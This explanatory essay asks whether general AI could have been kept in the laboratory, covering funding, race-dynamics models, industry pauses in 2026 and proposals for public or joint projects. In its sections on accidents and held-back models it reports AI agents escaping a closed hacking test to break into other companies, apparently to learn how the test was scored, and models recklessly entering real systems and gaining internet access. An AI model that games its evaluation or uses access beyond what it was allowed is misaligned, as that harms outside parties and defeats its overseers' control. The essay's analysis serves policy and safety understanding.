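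Hassabis's practical proposals have become much smaller than his original hope. In July 2026, he called for an American standards body, modelled on the organisation that oversees stockbrokers, which the industry would fund and government would supervise. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that companies could at first volunteer their models for testing 30 days before general release, and that the tests might later become compulsory. Three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he planned to spend more time on drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, while a colleague took over Gemini.

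## Whether AI could have stayed in the laboratory

General AI could have stayed in the laboratory longer in at least three ways. A company with a lead could have waited alone, as Google more or less did until ChatGPT appeared. The leading companies could have agreed to wait together. Or a public body could have run the research, as in the CERN-like project that Hassabis says he wanted. Each would have required funding that didn't depend on selling a product, some protection against imitators and rivals, a way to find faults without the public's help, and experiments that were themselves harmless.

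### Paying for research without a product

Money was not a serious obstacle to keeping AI in the laboratory at first. Outside estimates put the computing for GPT-3, in 2020, at several million dollars, and Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A science ministry could have afforded either model, and Google was already spending more than that on DeepMind every year.

By 2026, the leading companies were spending far more. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so its costs were about $7 billion a month. The entire Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, or roughly $6.5 billion today.

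Some investors will pay for research without a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and announced that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe AI more capable than people. By April 2025, it had raised about $3 billion. Few academic laboratories could hope to raise that much, but it would cover OpenAI's costs for only two weeks. The investors presumably expect a very large return eventually, so they might have little patience with a laboratory that planned to wait 20 years before selling anything.

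Public spending on AI for science has been small by comparison. The US government's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, aims to speed up research with AI. A report carried by NetEase says the Department of Energy allocated $320 million to it, about what OpenAI spends in a day and a half. The department also depends on the companies. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI among the 24 organisations that signed agreements with the department.

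Governments have paid for much bigger projects. The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion, well over $200 billion in today's money. But Congress paid because it wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the moon, and a public AI project with a budget that size would probably have had to join a race too.

OpenAI's costs overstate what a laboratory would have needed, since much of the money goes on serving customers or keeping up with competitors. A patient project could also have waited for cheaper chips. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $60 million in ten years. (Chips have improved so quickly partly because AI companies buy so many of them, so a quieter field would have had to wait longer.)

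Hassabis himself sees commercial income as necessary. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he says that even Google did not have enough computing power for two leading AI projects, which is one reason it merged its laboratories. He also argues that commercial success lets the company keep giving away tools like AlphaFold.

### How soon others could catch up

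Any plan to keep AI in the laboratory would have had to start early, because Google published the transformer design in 2017. Hassabis said at Stanford that the success of transformers with language was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years, according to the transcript McDowell published. A system could learn language from internet text alone, without acting in the real world or a simulation. This made AI a commercial technology that companies could improve with engineering and money, which many of them had.

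Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper later left Google, seven to start companies and one to join OpenAI. California law voids most contracts that would have stopped them.

Keeping a model inside the company slows imitation, because rivals cannot query it or train their own models on its answers. Releasing the model but keeping its method secret slows them less. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download.

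A public project might not have kept its models in the laboratory anyway. In 2022, BigScience, a group of over 1,000 researchers, used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. They let people download BLOOM that July, months before ChatGPT came out, because they wanted to make large language models available to researchers outside the big companies.

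By 2026, the leaders had less time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped improving its models, the rival would need about a year to catch up. These figures are judgements, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten to allow the decade or two that Hassabis had in mind.

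### Teams that trade safety for speed

A company that expects a rival to catch up has a reason to cut its precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

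A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

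s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's level, s, which would give it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. This means the leader can take every precaution if its lead is big enough, but very few if the second team is close behind.

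Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. With more teams, the winner is then more likely to be very capable, and very capable teams take fewer risks.

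More knowledge also makes the race more dangerous in this example, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation. A team that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions sharply. (When enmity is low and capability matters little, though, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability.)

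A joint project does better in this model. Merging teams leaves fewer competitors, and a single team has no reason to cut corners. The model also explains how one company could be careful while it was far ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues left out time, so in their model a team cannot slow down and see how its rivals respond, and nobody loses anything by waiting longer for a cure.

### What changes when the race is less extreme

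In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest lead guarantees victory and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes both assumptions. When luck also affects who wins, cutting corners gains a team less, so the race is usually safer. In such a race, knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the danger, because teams that find they are far apart compete less fiercely. But the danger rises if losers can also cause a disaster, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

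AI in 2026 fits these revised assumptions better. Several companies share the market, and more than one has had serious accidents. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it. A laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that one careless team can make others careless.

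Rivals can also restrain one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both firms rises as the more advanced one gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can slow down without a government telling them to. In between, either outcome is possible. An agreement might help most in this middle range by giving each firm reason to expect the other to wait.

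However, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product. A firm that breaks an agreement to hold back can then build a bigger lead before its rivals respond. Keeping AI in the laboratory would make this problem worse, because rivals could no longer judge each other's progress from public products. An agreement would therefore need inspectors with access to unreleased models.

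Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a common rule might slow companies down. His example covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months. If they all follow the rule that is jointly best for them, it takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. If only one company holds back, the benefit is much smaller, because its rivals slow down only partly.

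Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate the argument and are not a forecast. The common rule also leaves companies using only 0.06 percent of their computing power to improve their models, nearly a halt to that work. Gan does not count what customers and patients lose by waiting, and a government that did would presumably choose a faster pace.

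In the same model, companies slow down just as much if they all publish their discoveries about capabilities immediately, since nobody can then get ahead. The Bermuda Principles had a similar effect on genome laboratories. But foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out of the model, would read the discoveries too.

### Finding faults without the public

Hassabis told Fortune that putting models into Google's products immediately brings "great feedback from users". A laboratory can get some of that feedback from its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model that works on long tasks. They found new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to build better tests.

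Even fairly rare faults can come up this way. If 5,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in a million tasks will appear about every ten days. But employees of an AI company differ from the public. Hardly any are children, and few will ask a chatbot for medical advice in a language its makers don't speak. A public project with thousands of scientists at many universities would have had more varied users, though still few teenagers.

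Private tests can also reveal a dangerous ability before criminals have access to it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. It then required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the public had made this discovery, it would have been too late to restrict access.

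OpenAI estimates that monitoring of this kind uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the amount being monitored. A company in a close race has a reason to do less of it, whereas a public project or a group of companies bound by the same rule could do it without falling behind.

### Accidents before release

A model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

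Anthropic also had accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. It found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

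Keeping AI in the laboratory would not have prevented these accidents, since they happened during testing. It could even have meant more years of experiments with increasingly capable models that outsiders knew little about. But researchers under less pressure might have built stronger barriers first. OpenAI says that tightening security after the July incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. In October, the company stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

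Public ownership would not have guaranteed more care. The Human Genome Project's leaders put the schedule ahead of a promise to a blood donor. A public AI laboratory racing to beat another country might have done the same.

Secrecy makes such accidents harder to learn from. Outsiders heard about the 2026 accidents because they affected other companies and the developers published reports. A laboratory could keep quiet about an accident that affected no one outside it. Government oversight does not necessarily solve this. American officials review new models under a voluntary scheme, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules are not public. A joint project could have committed to reporting every serious accident while leaving out details that would help an attacker. CERN's requirement to publish its results would be a starting point, but CERN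 has no comparable reason to keep methods secret.

### What companies held back in 2026

AI companies kept some models in the laboratory in 2026, but only briefly. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. The company gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

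OpenAI paused training and held back models. For two weeks during the summer, it stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. In September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

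| What the company held back | How long |
|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Nine weeks, until Anthropic released a similar model |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

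These decisions show that a company can stop when it sees a specific danger, even when it has strong rivals. The restriction on Mythos gave some organisations time to fix their software before everyone had access to similar abilities. OpenAI shelved a nearly finished product when revenue mattered a great deal.

But the delays were short, and rivals did not match them. Days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the summer pause. On 29 September, in the middle of its second pause, it presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly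 also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, Basu writes.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not think such pauses were enough. In early September, he wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer" (reported in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established".

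In 2026, companies also used unreleased models for research. OpenAI's model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Anthropic's produced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Scientists got the results while the models stayed inside the companies, which is close to what Hassabis wanted. But revenue from public products helped pay for the models, and the companies were using them to compete with each other.

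### Which version could have worked

The only kind of restraint anyone has really tried with general AI is one company waiting alone. Google waited about three years and probably couldn't have waited much longer, even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Two engineers who had left Google after failing to get their chatbot released opened their own to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Somebody would probably have discovered the demand for chatbots within a year or two.

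The leading companies had the best chance of reaching an agreement around 2020, when only a handful of organisations could train a large language model. But few people then thought the models valuable or dangerous enough to need an agreement. By 2026 many people did, and in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. Those who signed acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind.

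By then, slowing down had also become riskier. Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and American companies feared that China would take the lead. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products looks much like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government limits could mainly protect the profits of existing firms.

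In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". It has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop their models, as Gan points out. Better audits may make the work safer, but the accord gives companies no reason to wait.

A public project would have needed the most political power, because it could have kept AI in the laboratory only if the law also stopped private companies from building it. American law set a precedent when it made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Uranium was also much easier to control than computer chips, because companies originally designed many of those chips for video games and sold them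 to anyone. Legislators in several countries would have had to restrict large training runs before 2020, while the public saw little reason to worry about them.

Keeping AI in the laboratory for Hassabis's 10 or 20 years therefore looks unrealistic under any of the three plans. A government could have funded a good public laboratory, which would have produced specialised tools like AlphaFold, but private companies would very likely have released general AI in the meantime.

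A delay of several months to a year before each major release was more realistic, if the law required it of every company. Drug companies accept long trials partly because their competitors have to run them too. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials test their models before release, so part of the testing system already exists. A binding version would also have to cover training and internal tests, where the accidents of 2026 happened. Selected scientists could use the models during the wait, as software companies used Mythos. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the United States could stop advancing altogether for about a year before its closest rival caught up. A longer halt would require that rival, most likely China, to accept the same rule.
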